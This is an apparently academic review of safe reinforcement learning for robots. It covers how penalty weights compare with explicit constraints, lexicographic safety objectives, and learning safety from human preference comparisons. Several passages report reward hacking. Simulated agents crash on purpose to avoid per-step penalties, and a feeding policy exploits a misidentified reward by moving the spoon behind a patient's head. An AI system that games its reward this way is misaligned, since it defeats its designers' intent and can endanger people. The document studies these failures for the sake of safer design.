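Comparing the penalty with the largest reward in the formula, as designers often do, can be misleading. Vu and Liu (2026), in *Towards Adaptive Interaction Strategies for Human Companion Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a wheeled robot to accompany someone on foot. The robot earns 50 for being within 0.75 m of the person and loses 200 for coming too close to an obstacle. They write that the policy "strictly prioritizes safety" over everything else because the penalty is so much larger.

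But the robot can earn the 50 at every step, and the policy takes 30 steps a second, so four steps of successful tracking, or 0.13 seconds, offset one penalty. Suppose going round an obstacle would take the robot out of range for a second, so that it lost 30 tracking rewards, or 1,500. If it could stay in range by spending six steps too close to the obstacle, it would lose only 1,200, so the unsafe route would score higher.

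If a collision ends the run, the robot also loses its future tracking rewards. With a discount of 0.99 per step, a reward of 50 per step, continued indefinitely, adds up to 5,000. A collision would therefore lower the total by 5,200, with only 200 of that coming from the stated penalty. Safety would still not take strict priority, because a 25% chance of an immediate collision would score the same as a certain one-second detour.

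Vu and Liu count a collision as a failure when they test the robot, but they don't say whether a collision ended a training run or which discount they used, so readers can't tell which calculation applies. Neither calculation supports the word "strictly". Such omissions are common. Of the ten papers Knox and colleagues examined closely, only one fully described the reward, the discount, the length of a step and the conditions for ending a run.

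The reward doesn't provide the guarantee that Vu and Liu attribute to it, but the companion robot may still be safe. Its policy only chooses among positions that other software has already cleared of obstacles, and a separate filter keeps the robot out of the person's intimate space.

Larger ratios need the same check. *Risk-anticipatory autonomous driving strategies considering vehicles' weights* (2024) gives collisions a weight of 100 and speed a weight of 2. The speed term runs from 0 to 1 and is added at every step, so 50 steps at top speed add as much reward as one collision subtracts.

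Ending the episode when the robot collides can also encourage collisions. If each step carries a penalty, a collision lets the robot avoid the penalties for the remaining steps. This may have happened in preliminary work reported in Hao's *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026). Hao trained a simulated robot arm to reach a goal past two pillars. When collisions ended the episode, a policy with no penalty for coming close to the pillars collided in 100% of its training episodes. Hao regarded this as a failure to learn that would have spoiled the comparison, and in the main experiment let the arm pass through the pillars at a penalty of 0.2 per step.

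The other terms in Hao's reward suggest an explanation. The penalty for each step is 0.05 plus the distance to the goal in metres. If the preliminary runs used the same weights, an agent that hadn't yet learned to find the goal would lose less reward by crashing at once than by moving about for another four steps.

### Penalizing closeness as well as contact

Hao's main experiment, from November 2026, is the best recent evidence for penalties, but it also shows that the results depend heavily on what the penalties measure. The policy received the arm's position and speed and the goal's location. It could learn about the pillars, which drifted by up to 15 mm, only through the reward.

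A penalty for contact is zero at every distance outside the pillar, whether the gap is one millimetre or a hundred. Since each step has a cost, the best path under such a reward runs right along the surface. Hao therefore added an artificial potential field, a penalty that starts at a set distance and grows as the arm gets closer. For a gap of *d* millimetres, the penalty at each step was

$$1.5\left(\frac{80-d}{80}\right)^2 \quad \text{for } 0 \le d < 80$$

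This comes to about 0.38 at 40 mm and 1.5 at the surface. Hao trained all the policies on pillars with a 30 mm radius, then tested them on wider pillars without retraining. A safe success means the arm reached the goal without touching a pillar.

| Penalties in training | Smallest gap, 30 mm pillars | Safe success, 30 mm pillars | Safe success, 55 mm pillars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact, 0.2 per step | 9.6 mm | 92.5% | 9.5% |
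| Contact, 5 per step | 9.9 mm | 94.8% | 8.8% |
| Contact, 10 per step | 17.3 mm | 90.2% | 18.0% |
| Contact, 0.2 per step, plus closeness | 47.9 mm | 94.3% | 89.4% |

Making contact 25 or 50 times as expensive did little for the margin. Hao repeated the training ten times at each of the higher penalties. Only one policy at the lower of them, and two at the higher, achieved a safe success rate of at least 50% on the widest pillars. All 30 policies trained with the closeness penalty did. The highest contact penalty did reduce collisions with the original pillars from 6.5% to 1.0%, so it worked on the event that it priced. It just didn't reliably give the arm any room for error. (The last row of the table also includes a penalty for passing over the pillars, but that penalty produced no extra margin when Hao tested it without the closeness term.)

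The closeness penalty also made learning faster. The typical policy stopped colliding within 15,000 training steps, compared with 127,500 when only contact was penalized. Dense penalties generally have this advantage because they give feedback at many steps instead of only at an accident. Abouelazm and colleagues recommend using both a continuous penalty for risk and a separate one for collisions. The collision penalty can also depend on severity. In one version they review, it is proportional to 0.5 plus the square of the speed, so the penalty for hitting something at 2 m/s is six times the penalty at 0.5 m/s.

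The extra room made the arm's path about 19% longer, and by the end of training the arm reached the goal in 93.5% of attempts, compared with 99.0% without the closeness penalty. The penalty also discouraged closeness without setting a minimum distance. It began at 80 mm, but the arm kept a distance of only 48 mm, presumably because a wider path would have lost more reward than it avoided in penalties.

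The result held with two other training algorithms and when the policy could see the pillars. But it comes from a single simulated task. Hao tried only two higher contact penalties in full and did not compare the method with training under an explicit constraint. The margin was also fixed, since an arm that can't see the pillars can't give a wider one more room. The policy succeeded because its 48 mm margin was larger than the 25 mm by which the pillars grew.

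### Raising the weight in stages

Part of the appeal of penalties is that they are simple. A designer adds one term to the reward and keeps the same training algorithm. The usual objection to making the term large is that a robot may learn to stand still, and the break-even formula shows why. For a policy that collides in a fraction *q* of its trips, setting out beats staying in the dock only if

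$$c < \frac{10(1-q)}{q}$$

A beginner robot that collides on 20% of its trips gains from leaving the dock only if the penalty is below 40. At a collision rate of 1% the limit is 990, and at 0.1% it is 9,990. If the designer sets the penalty at one million from the start, the beginner earns the most reward by never leaving the dock, so it gets no practice.

Knox and colleagues suggest raising the penalty during training. The designer first works out the final penalty from the level of risk acceptable in the real world. Training starts with a much smaller penalty, which rises to the final value as the policy improves. They also mention starting from a policy that is already fairly good, so that a high penalty doesn't result in a policy that does nothing.

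Staging differs from ordinary trial and error because the designer doesn't choose the final weight for its effect on training. The intermediate weights are temporary, and the policy finishes training on the intended reward. Staging can't remove the variance problem, because it postpones the largest penalties until the policy rarely collides, when informative collisions are hardest to find.

### Exact and inexact penalties

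A penalty with a finite weight can be exact, meaning that the best policy under the penalized reward is also the best policy under the limit. Ni, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control*, prove that a penalty slightly larger than the reward for success can be enough. In their setting, a run ends when the robot reaches its goal, breaks a limit or runs out of time. Rewards are not discounted, and an action taken in a given state always has the same result. They also assume that running costs such as fuel are too small to cancel the reward for success, and that the robot earns nothing for merely getting closer to the goal.

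Under these conditions, a penalty of 11 would be enough for the fetch robot. Each plan is certain either to hit somebody or to avoid everyone, so the robot never has to weigh a small chance of a collision against a large chance of success. A plan that hits somebody ends there with a loss of at least 11 and no delivery, while a safe delivery earns more than 0. Real people are less predictable, and once there is any randomness, the break-even formula applies again. A penalty of 11 then makes setting out worthwhile as long as fewer than 48% of trips end in a collision.

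The ban on rewards for getting closer can also make learning very slow, because the robot earns nothing until it arrives. Ni and colleagues deal with this by training on easier problems first. The robot learns to reach the goal quickly with no limits on the way, then to do so within the limits, and finally to minimize the cost the designer cares about. Each solution provides a starting policy for the next problem, and the second solution also shows how large the running costs can get.

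Randomness need not rule out exactness if the requirement is a limit on average cost. Write *J* for a policy's expected return, *C* for its expected cost and *d* for the limit. The designer can penalize only the part of the cost above the limit:

$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi) - \kappa \max\big(0,\; C(\pi) - d\big)$$

Ni and colleagues describe a 2022 method of this kind, penalized proximal policy optimization. It gives the same solution as the constrained problem if the weight κ is larger than the greatest Lagrange multiplier, which measures how fast the best achievable return rises as the limit is loosened. For example, if each extra breach per run could raise the return by at most 50, a weight of 60 would ensure that every breach above the limit lowered the total reward. But nobody knows that maximum in advance, and Ni and colleagues object that the 2022 method doesn't say what range of weights to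 use. If the weight is too small, the equivalence is lost, and if it is too large, training can become unstable.

Squaring the excess makes the penalty smoother, but it is no longer exact. In the same example, if the robot gains 50 per breach and is penalized *w* times the square of the excess, its total reward is highest at an excess of 25/*w*. Doubling the weight halves the excess, but no finite weight brings it to zero, because a very small excess adds almost no penalty.

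Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, keep the smoothness by adding a squared correction to a method that enforces the limit with a multiplier. The correction is zero whenever the policy is within the limit, and they prove that the same policies satisfy the standard conditions for an optimum in the combined problem and in the original constrained one. Their objection to relying on a penalty alone is mostly practical, because the weight often has to be large and needs careful tuning, and a poor choice leaves the policy either too cautious or still over the limit.

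To use an exact penalty on average cost, the designer therefore has to set an explicit limit *d* before choosing a weight. The limit defines how much cost is acceptable, and the weight only has to be large enough to enforce it.

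## Safety limits that no penalty weight can reproduce

An ordinary weighted penalty doesn't require the designer to state a limit, whereas an exact penalty on average cost does. For some limits on average cost, no weight in an ordinary penalty leads to the same policy as the constraint, so a constraint is more than an indirect way of choosing a weight. A problem with two states is enough to show this.

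### A limit that calls for randomness

In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári (2020) describes an agent that starts each run in either a left or a right state. It can stay in either state, but can cross only from left to right.

| Move | Task reward | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on the left | 0 | 0 |
| Cross to the right | 1 | −1 |
| Stay on the right | 1 | 1 |

The discount γ is 0, so nothing after the first move counts. The constraint is that the safety score must average at least 0 over all runs. Suppose that 80% of runs start on the left, and that the agent stays there with probability *p*. The averages are then

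$$\text{task} = 1 - 0.8p, \qquad \text{safety} = 0.8p - 0.6$$

The safety average reaches 0 at *p* = 0.75. Since the task reward falls as *p* rises, the best policy within the limit stays on the left 75% of the time and earns 0.4. A deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in the same state, either always crosses and breaks the limit or always stays and earns 0.2.

Now replace the limit with a weight *w* on the safety score. The total becomes

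$$(1 - 0.8p) + w(0.8p - 0.6) = 1 - 0.6w + 0.8(w - 1)p$$

If *w* is below 1, the total is highest at *p* = 0, so the agent always crosses. If *w* is above 1, it never does. At exactly 1, the last term disappears and every policy scores 0.4. Tuning the weight therefore cannot make staying 75% of the time the only optimal policy.

A policy that mixes two actions here earns the average of what each would earn alone, which can't exceed the higher of the two. If policies are compared by a single total, a mixture can therefore be among the best only if the two actions tie, and then every other mixture of them is equally good.

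The weight of 1 is the optimal Lagrange multiplier in this example, since loosening the limit by a small amount raises the best task reward by the same amount. But using that multiplier as a weight in the reward and training as usual doesn't guarantee a solution to the constrained problem. The policy that solves it is one of the best policies at that weight, but so is the policy that always crosses, and nothing in ordinary training favors one over the other. Szepesvári calls the belief that knowing the multiplier is enough the scalarization fallacy. The exact penalty does work here, because with any weight above 1 on the shortfall in the safety average, the total peaks at *p* = 0.75. But computing that penalty requires the policy's average over all starting positions, so the designer can't assign it step by step as part of a reward.

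The same problem arises in more practical tasks. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, consider a robot that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and otherwise as much as possible in the space between them. It can do this by choosing between its two available moves with equal probability at each point. Suppose the designer instead gives 1 point for each step in between and the same weight to each step in either region. If the weight is below 1, the robot spends half its time in between, which leaves too little for the regions. If the weight is above 1, the robot settles in one region for good. If it is exactly 1, all policies score the same. To solve this, they keep adjusting the weights while the robot works and give the current weights to the policy as an input. The robot then meets the requirements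 over time, although no fixed weights would ensure this.

Szepesvári's example also shows that an average limit can, oddly, make the best behaviour in one place depend on how often the agent starts somewhere else. If only 60% of runs start on the left, the best policy stays there a third of the time, and if 50% do, it always crosses. This happens because runs that start on the right help meet the limit without the agent doing anything. Similarly, a limit on the fetch robot's average crowding would let it take more risks in a busy ward if it spent most of its day in an empty storeroom.

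### What a single reward can express

These examples bear on the reward hypothesis, the computer scientist Richard Sutton's claim that all goals and purposes amount to maximizing the expected sum of one number received over time. If this were true without exception, a designer would never need a separate constraint.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what the claim assumes. They treat a goal as a set of preferences among uncertain prospects, where a prospect gives the probability of each possible history of events. They prove that a reward depending only on the latest step can represent the preferences if, and only if, five axioms hold:

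- Completeness: for any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing A and B in the same proportion with the same third prospect doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor between 0 and 1, which can depend on that step.

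A limit on average cost breaks both independence and continuity. Bowling and colleagues show this with an abstract example, and a similar one works for the fetch robot. Suppose the robot may average at most 0.2 steps per run too close to people. Plan A averages 0.2 steps and a return of 5, and plan B averages 0.4 steps and a return of 8. Only A is within the limit, so A is better. Now suppose people cancel half of all deliveries at random, and the robot spends those runs in its dock with no cost or return. Plan A then averages 0.1 steps and a return of 2.5, and plan B averages 0.2 steps and a return of 4. Both are within the limit, so B is now better, a reversal that independence rules out.

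Plan A is better than staying in the dock, which is better than plan B. Continuity therefore requires some mixture of A and B to be exactly as good as staying in the dock. No such mixture exists, because plan A is already at the limit, and using plan B in even one run in a million would break the limit and make the mixture worse than the dock.

This could be a criticism of the hypothesis or of average limits. Szepesvári takes the first view and considers the hypothesis limiting for anyone whose problem includes such constraints. But cancelled deliveries don't seem to justify a riskier plan, so the axioms also give some reason to doubt average limits.

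Skalse and Abate (2023), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a broader result about rules that rank policies by several separate rewards. A single Markovian reward, one that depends only on the current state and action, can give the same ranking only when the rule is equivalent to a fixed weighted sum of those rewards. It therefore cannot reproduce rules that maximize one reward subject to a minimum on another, maximize the worst of several rewards, count how many thresholds a policy meets, or give one reward strict priority over another. The only exceptions are degenerate cases, such as a minimum that every policy already meets.

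They find similar limits for two other kinds of objective. Standard forms of risk aversion, such as preferring a certain 5 points to an even chance of 11 or nothing, have no equivalent Markovian reward when the discount is at least 0.5. Requirements about what the agent could do, such as always being able to return to its starting point, typically have no equivalent Markovian reward either. An example is requiring a fetch robot never to drive into a spot it can't back out of.

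The strength of these results depends on what it means for a reward to express a task. Skalse and Abate require it to rank all policies correctly. If it only had to make one chosen deterministic policy the best, a suitable reward would always exist. It could give 1 point whenever the agent does what that policy would do and 0 otherwise, but a designer who could write that reward would already have the policy. Skalse and Abate defend the stricter test by arguing that training in complex environments rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones sensibly.

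### Ranking safety strictly above the task

Some designers do not want to trade away any safety, however much task value they would gain. A lexicographic objective prevents this trade by comparing policies on safety first and on task value only when they are equally safe, just as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when the first letters match.

Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, derive such objectives from preferences. They build on a 1954 theorem by Melvin Hausner, who kept the axioms of completeness, transitivity and independence but dropped continuity. Hausner's theorem represents preferences with a list of numbers in order of priority instead of a single number. Shakerinava and colleagues add a "Safety First" axiom, under which one outcome is so bad that any chance of it, however small, makes a prospect worse than every safe prospect.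 They prove that two numbers are then enough. The agent first compares options by the probability of avoiding the bad outcome, then breaks ties by expected task value.

Keeping independence preserves two convenient properties of ordinary problems:

| | Ordinary reward | Safety ranked first | Limit on average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axioms broken | None | Continuity | Independence and continuity |
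| Some deterministic policy is best | Yes | Yes | Not always |
| One policy is best from every starting state | Yes | Yes | Not always |

In the two-state example, an agent that ranks the safety score first stays on the left whenever it starts there. It earns 0.2 instead of 0.4, but its behaviour no longer depends on how many easy runs it gets. The proof for the middle column covers finite problems and requires a discount on every component, including safety. A plain probability of ever causing harm has no discount, so the theorem does not directly cover it.

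Strict priority is a demanding standard for a robot that works near people. If one route carries a collision risk of one in a billion and another carries half that but takes all day, the robot must take the slower one. If it can stay in its dock at no risk, it must never leave. The task affects a choice only when the estimated risks are exactly equal, which they almost never are, so estimation error could decide most choices. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that few practical settings may rule out all trade-offs. Some earlier methods let the agent give up a stated amount of the higher-priority objective, but this tolerance is another limit that somebody has to choose.

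Algorithms for lexicographic objectives exist. For example, *LexiSafe* (2026) ranks safety above reward when training on previously recorded data. Even when such an algorithm is proven to eventually find a good policy, training can still be unsafe, as *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out about one family of these algorithms.

### When a large penalty is enough

Any weight above 1 in the two-state example also leads to the policy that always stays, so an ordinary penalty can find the safest policy there but not the best policy under the average limit.

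This extends to other finite problems. With finitely many states and actions, there are finitely many deterministic policies, so there is a smallest non-zero difference δ in accident probability between them. Let *G* be the largest difference in task return. If one accident ends the run and there is no discount, a penalty above *G*/δ outweighs any gain from choosing a less safe policy. With *G* = 10 and δ = 1 in 100,000, this threshold is one million, as in the break-even calculation.

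*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula of the same kind. The penalty is the range of rewards per step multiplied by the longest expected run, divided by a measure of how much a change of policy affects the chance of ending safely. The less control the robot has over its safety, the larger the penalty. These quantities are impractical to calculate exactly in a large problem, so the paper's algorithm estimates the penalty from the returns it predicts during training. In a small grid world with lava, larger penalties slowed learning.

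For a strict rule against ever entering the failure set, a stronger result is available. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, prove that above some finite penalty, every best policy is safe and also earns as much as any safe policy can. Their conditions are that:

- an action in a given state always has the same result;
- the robot starts where it can still avoid failure forever;
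- once failure is unavoidable, it happens within a fixed number of steps;
- rewards are bounded and discounted.

Ni and colleagues' result, in which a penalty slightly above the reward for success was enough, had no discount. With a discount, the penalty also has to make up for arriving late. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, give a sufficient size for a penalty *C* that repeats at every step after the failure:

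$$C > \frac{r_{max} - r_{min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{max}$$

Here *H* is the longest possible delay between failure becoming unavoidable and failure happening, and the other symbols are the highest and lowest reward per step. The formula compares the worst return from staying safe with the best return a robot could collect before failing. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, a delay of five steps requires a penalty worth 5.2 points in total at the moment of failure. A delay of 100 steps requires 173, and one of 500 steps about 15,100. The required penalty is therefore much smaller for a robot that can brake in half a second than for a machine whose failure can become unavoidable long before it happens. Massiani and colleagues suggest penalizing the first state from which failure is unavoidable instead of the failure itself, which shortens the delay before the penalty.

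The penalty needed depends just as much on the rest of the reward. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. When it earned 1 point only for reaching its target orbit, any penalty above zero was enough. When it earned the point for being near the right altitude at any speed, even while heading towards failure, the penalty had to be 111.

A limit of zero differs from other average limits because an average of numbers that are never negative is zero only if every number is zero, so safe runs cannot offset risky ones. The designer could delete every action that leads into the unavoidable-failure set, leaving an ordinary problem with an ordinary reward. If the limit permits even a little risk, the tie returns. Massiani and colleagues give an example in which the best policy takes a fatal action 10% of the time, and a penalty of 10 makes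 all policies equal.

Real robots meet these conditions only approximately. People, for example, move unpredictably. If disturbances could cause a failure from every state, Massiani and colleagues recommend considering a limit on risk instead. They also leave open whether the guarantee holds when neural networks represent the policies and value estimates, as they do in most robot learning.

### How much the gap matters in practice

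If the designer sets the penalty weight too high, the gap mainly reduces return. In the two-state example, the agent then earns 0.2 instead of 0.4 and stays within the limit. This loss is large, but the example has only one decision. Szepesvári notes that a finite problem with *n* constraints always has a best policy that randomizes in at most *n* states. With one limit and thousands of states, replacing the single random choice with the safer action will probably reduce return only slightly in most cases, although the loss can be large if that choice is critical.

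Many physical trade-offs don't have the gap, because the robot can choose something in between. Suppose the fetch robot's return is ten times its speed, its cost is the square of its speed, and the limit on cost is 0.25. The limit allows speeds up to 0.5. With a penalty weight *w*, the best speed is 5/*w*, so a weight of 10 gives exactly 0.5, with no ties. Randomizing would not help, since alternating between fast and slow has a higher average cost than driving steadily at the average speed.

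The weight is still less convenient than the limit. If the value of each delivery doubles and nobody changes the weight, the best speed rises to 1 and the cost rises to four times the limit. Under a constraint, the robot would keep driving at 0.5. For most engineers, this is probably a better reason to state a limit than the fact that no weight can solve some problems.

Ties cause more trouble when someone infers a reward from behaviour, because a single reward inferred from a demonstrator who obeys a limit can give unsafe policies the same score as the demonstrator's. Ties also matter at deployment. Szepesvári observes that random choices are hard to defend in applications such as autonomous driving, where people expect explanations, so an engineer may prefer to have the robot always take its most probable action. In the version of the two-state example where 60% of runs start on the left,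 the best policy crosses two times out of three. If the robot always takes its most probable action, it always crosses, and the safety average drops from 0 to −0.2. An engineer who removes the randomness from a trained policy therefore has to measure its safety average again.

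## Learning safety inside one reward from human comparisons

Raters can penalize hazards that no designer wrote a rule for, such as a robot that rolls up silently behind a patient. They may also agree about safety more than about anything else. One rater may care most about speed, another about noise and a third about spills, but hardly anyone wants the robot to hit people. If raters do agree most about safety, it is the part of a learned reward that depends least on who they were, and engineers could reuse it for tasks that no rater has seen. That is probably the best argument for learning safety inside a single reward. In practice, it depends on how much of the raters' knowledge reaches the finished policy, and some can be lost at every step.

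### Choosing the clips

The engineers first cut recordings of the fetch robot into clips. Suppose each run lasts 20 seconds, each clip lasts two seconds, and the robot hits somebody in one run out of a thousand. About one clip in 10,000 then shows a collision. If the engineers draw 1,000 clips at random to make 500 pairs, there is a 90% chance that none of them shows a collision. In that case, the comparisons provide no direct evidence of how bad a collision is for fitting the reward.

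Public data does little to fill the gap. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) point out in *Position* that most public robot datasets contain almost only successes, because engineers use them to train robots by imitation and filter out the failures. Simulated recordings can also hide collisions. According to *Successful but Unsafe* (2026), tests of robots that follow verbal directions commonly let the robot slide along an obstacle after hitting it, so the run can continue after a collision.

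Raters can cause collisions in a simulator that nobody could stage with real people. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, trained a neural network on 600 recorded episodes of a driving game until it could predict the next image from the driver's actions. A person then used the network as a simulator, driving for about five minutes and deliberately going off the road. An older method, which searches for informative clips by optimisation, needed over three minutes of computing for each clip. The network can't predict failures well unless the original recordings include some. For real robots, Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest harmless versions of failures, such as letting the robot drop plastic cups instead of porcelain ones.

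### What raters see and get wrong

A rater who can't see that the robot passed within ten centimetres of somebody will choose between clips based on speed and smoothness. When the reward is fitted, that choice counts as evidence that the near miss didn't matter.

Wang, Xu and Huang (2026), in *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, simulated a robot sharing a home with a person and asked an expert to sort camera clips into safe operation, contact with the surroundings and contact with the person. The expert scored 74% with the three classes weighted equally. With only the cameras on the robot's arm and the person's head, the expert scored 34% for contact with the surroundings, because no camera covered the whole robot and light contact left no visible trace. Views from across the room raised the expert's score for predicting collisions by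 15 points. Each clip was only three still images, so people watching video would probably do better, but onboard cameras still seem a poor basis for judging clearance.

Raters also make mistakes, and a few wrong answers about unsafe clips can make a method fail. Kazantzidis and colleagues tested this by deliberately corrupting some of the raters' answers. When they changed 60% of the answers about pairs in which both clips were safe, their main method still kept the car on the road. When they corrupted answers about pairs with an unsafe clip, the same method partly withstood an error rate of 10% but broke down beyond 15%. If 50 of the fetch robot's 500 comparisons involved danger, eight wrong answers among those 50 would exceed 15%.

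Lin and Brown also found that randomly flipped answers made their robots less safe but barely affected task performance. A developer who checked only task performance would therefore miss the drop in safety.

### The size of the learned penalty

Now suppose that the clips do show collisions and the raters see them clearly. People prefer the clean run to the one with a collision 99% of the time, and the other 1% are slips. The Bradley–Terry formula converts this into a gap in total reward of

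$$\ln\frac{0.99}{0.01} = \ln 99 \approx 4.6$$

The reward gap is 4.6 whether the robot brushed someone's sleeve or knocked them down the stairs, because the comparisons record how reliably people prefer the clean run. People would prefer it almost every time in either case.

A task gain of 5 then outweighs a collision. The fit would produce that gain if people preferred a run with a delivery to one without it 99.3% of the time. If the two effects add up, a run that delivers the cup and hits somebody scores 0.4 higher than a run that does neither, and the formula predicts that 60% of people would prefer the run with the collision. By the earlier break-even calculation, a robot that receives 5 for a delivery and loses 4.6 for a collision gains reward on average by setting out unless more than 52% of its trips end in a collision.

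Having raters compare those two runs directly would correct the mistake. If 99% of them chose the run with no delivery and no collision, the penalty would have to rise to 9.6 to fit their answers. The learned penalty therefore depends on which task gains the raters weighed against a collision. A two-second clip will seldom contain both a collision and a whole delivery, so raters who see only such clips may never make this comparison.

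If nobody ever picks the collision, the best-fitting reward gap is infinite. The gap the network learns then depends on when training stops and how strongly the engineers discourage large outputs. Lin and Brown's learned reward was often much larger in scale than the task reward, so they penalized large values during the fit and rescaled the result afterward. The size of a learned penalty is therefore a poor measure of how serious people think the harm is.

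One remedy is to record whether safety was the reason for a rater's choice. Kazantzidis and colleagues asked raters whether each clip was safe, and asked for a preference only if both were. They trained the reward model to predict the safe clip with probability 1 when the other was unsafe, and the preferred clip with probability 0.75 when both were safe. The model reaches 0.75 when the clips' rewards differ by ln 3, or about 1.1, but no finite difference gives a probability of 1, so training keeps widening the gap. Safety judgements therefore get more weight within the single reward.

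In their tests, plain comparisons had no clear safety advantage over labelling individual moments as good, neutral or unsafe. Adding the safety question significantly reduced the time the car spent on the grass, and it added less than a second to the average comparison. The car also covered less track, partly because it slowed for bends. The evidence is limited to a driving game, ten test runs per method and mostly one person's answers, but the change takes little enough extra time to be worth trying elsewhere.

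They also extended the method to several hazards, with higher targets for hitting another car than for driving over a pothole. This makes the comparisons account for severity again, but it requires the designer to name and rank the hazards in advance, which loses some of the original appeal of learning from people.

### What a crowd agrees on

Lin and Brown assume that raters have different goals but the same aversion to harm. Each rater's reward for a step is a personal reward plus a shared safety penalty, which is −*K* if the step is unsafe and 0 otherwise. If runs last *L* steps and no personal reward is larger than *r*_max in either direction, the critical size of the penalty is

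$$K > 2L\,r_{max}$$

With 50 steps and personal rewards between −1 and 1, the penalty *K* must exceed 100, because a rater can value an unsafe run at up to 50 before the penalty and a safe run at as little as −50. Every rater then prefers every safe run to every unsafe one. Lin and Brown prove that a single reward fitted to unlimited comparisons keeps this ranking, whatever the mix of raters.

This supports the argument from agreement, but the condition is demanding. At ten steps a second, the penalty must exceed 100 for a five-second run and 1,200 for a one-minute run. Raters must also prefer a useless safe run to a perfect run with one unsafe step. The result concerns only the order of the runs, so a policy that maximizes the average learned reward may still have a small chance of an unsafe run if this allows better results in the others.

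The fitted reward also absorbs the raters' personal goals. When a crowd disagrees, the Bradley–Terry fit orders runs by how often each would win against the others, averaged over all the raters' comparisons. A group that supplies most of the comparisons therefore has the most influence. Suppose there are *T* runs in total. For each pair of runs that the crowd disagrees about, count the runs that the largest group ranks between them, and let *N* be the smallest such count. Lin and Brown prove that the learned ranking matches that group's own ranking exactly if its share of the comparisons exceeds

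$$\frac{T-1}{N+T}$$

With 100 runs, this share is 66% if *N* is 49 and 99% if *N* is 0. A smaller majority can still bias the ranking without fully determining it.

They tested this on six simulated tasks in which raters favoured different speeds, directions or destinations but shared a rule, such as a speed limit or a ban on entering certain areas. In the unbalanced version, one group supplied ten times as many comparisons as any other. They inspected the learned reward on two of the tasks and found that it scored safe clips above unsafe ones but overvalued whatever the majority liked. If most of the fetch robot's raters were night staff who wanted it slow and quiet, a daytime robot trained on their comparisons might be safe around people but deliver every cup late.

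To use the learned reward on a new task, a designer has to mix it with a reward for that task:

$$(1-\omega)\,r_{task} + \omega\,\hat r$$

The results varied widely with the weight ω. In the unbalanced tests, robots with ω at 0.1 did the task well but often broke the safety rule. At 0.9 they were safe on every task but did well only on those that suited the majority. The table compares this approach, averaged over ten weights, with two versions of Lin and Brown's proposed alternative. A task score of 1 equals the score of a method with access to the true safety cost, and a violation score of 1 equals that of a policy trained on the task reward alone.

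| Method | Task score, balanced | Violations, balanced | Task score, unbalanced | Violations, unbalanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed rewards | 1.07 | 0.35 | 0.93 | 0.45 |
| Skills trained through a learned reward | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Skills trained directly on comparisons | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.04 |

The averages somewhat understate how well mixed rewards can work, since nobody would deploy the worst weights. With balanced data and ω at 0.5, violations averaged only 0.05, with a task score of 0.82. But to find a good weight, the designer has to measure violations, which requires the written definition of safety that the comparisons were supposed to replace. Bad weights can raise violations so much that on one task, a simulated runner with a speed limit, the average over the ten weights was 1.17, which is worse than training with no safety signal.

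In a further test, the comparisons reflected only safety. Adding the reward learned from them to the task reward gave a task score of 1.04 and violations of 0.01, about as good as with the true cost. This suggests that the problem comes from mixing safety with personal goals, which is a good reason to consider learning a cost separately.

The alternative keeps the mixed comparisons but combines behaviours instead of rewards. A neural network groups the comparisons by the goal that probably motivated them, and the software trains a policy, called a skill, for each group. A second policy then chooses a skill at every step to maximize task reward. The resulting sequence contains no unsafe actions as long as none of the skills ever takes one.

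That guarantee covers only bans on particular actions. As Lin and Brown note, two skills might each stay within a limit of one unit of cost but incur it at different moments, so a robot that switched between them could incur two. Real skills are also imperfect, and on a task with randomly placed hazards, the two versions still committed 17% and 7% as many violations as the unconstrained policy.

A computer generated all the preferences in these experiments from known rewards. The shared penalty was 10 because larger penalties interfered with exploration. That is well below the theorem's threshold, which is 32 or 128, depending on clip length, for tasks with rewards of at most 1. The robots were mostly safe anyway, which is encouraging. But Lin and Brown acknowledge that it is still unknown whether real people's comparisons share this structure.

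### When something else predicts the choice

A learned reward can predict people's choices almost perfectly and still train a dangerous policy. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed this with three simulated robot arms in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They fitted each reward to 52,326 comparisons generated from a known "true" reward, then trained one policy on the fitted reward and another on the true one.

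| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In nearly all recordings of the feeding task, the spoon approached the patient's mouth from the front. The model learned to reward a low signed distance to the mouth, which is positive in front of the mouth and negative behind it. In the recordings, signed distance predicted the preferences as well as ordinary distance did. But during training, the policy could raise its reward further by moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. This policy earned a total learned reward of 277, compared with 124 for the policy that fed the patient properly, so the fault was in the reward, not the training algorithm.

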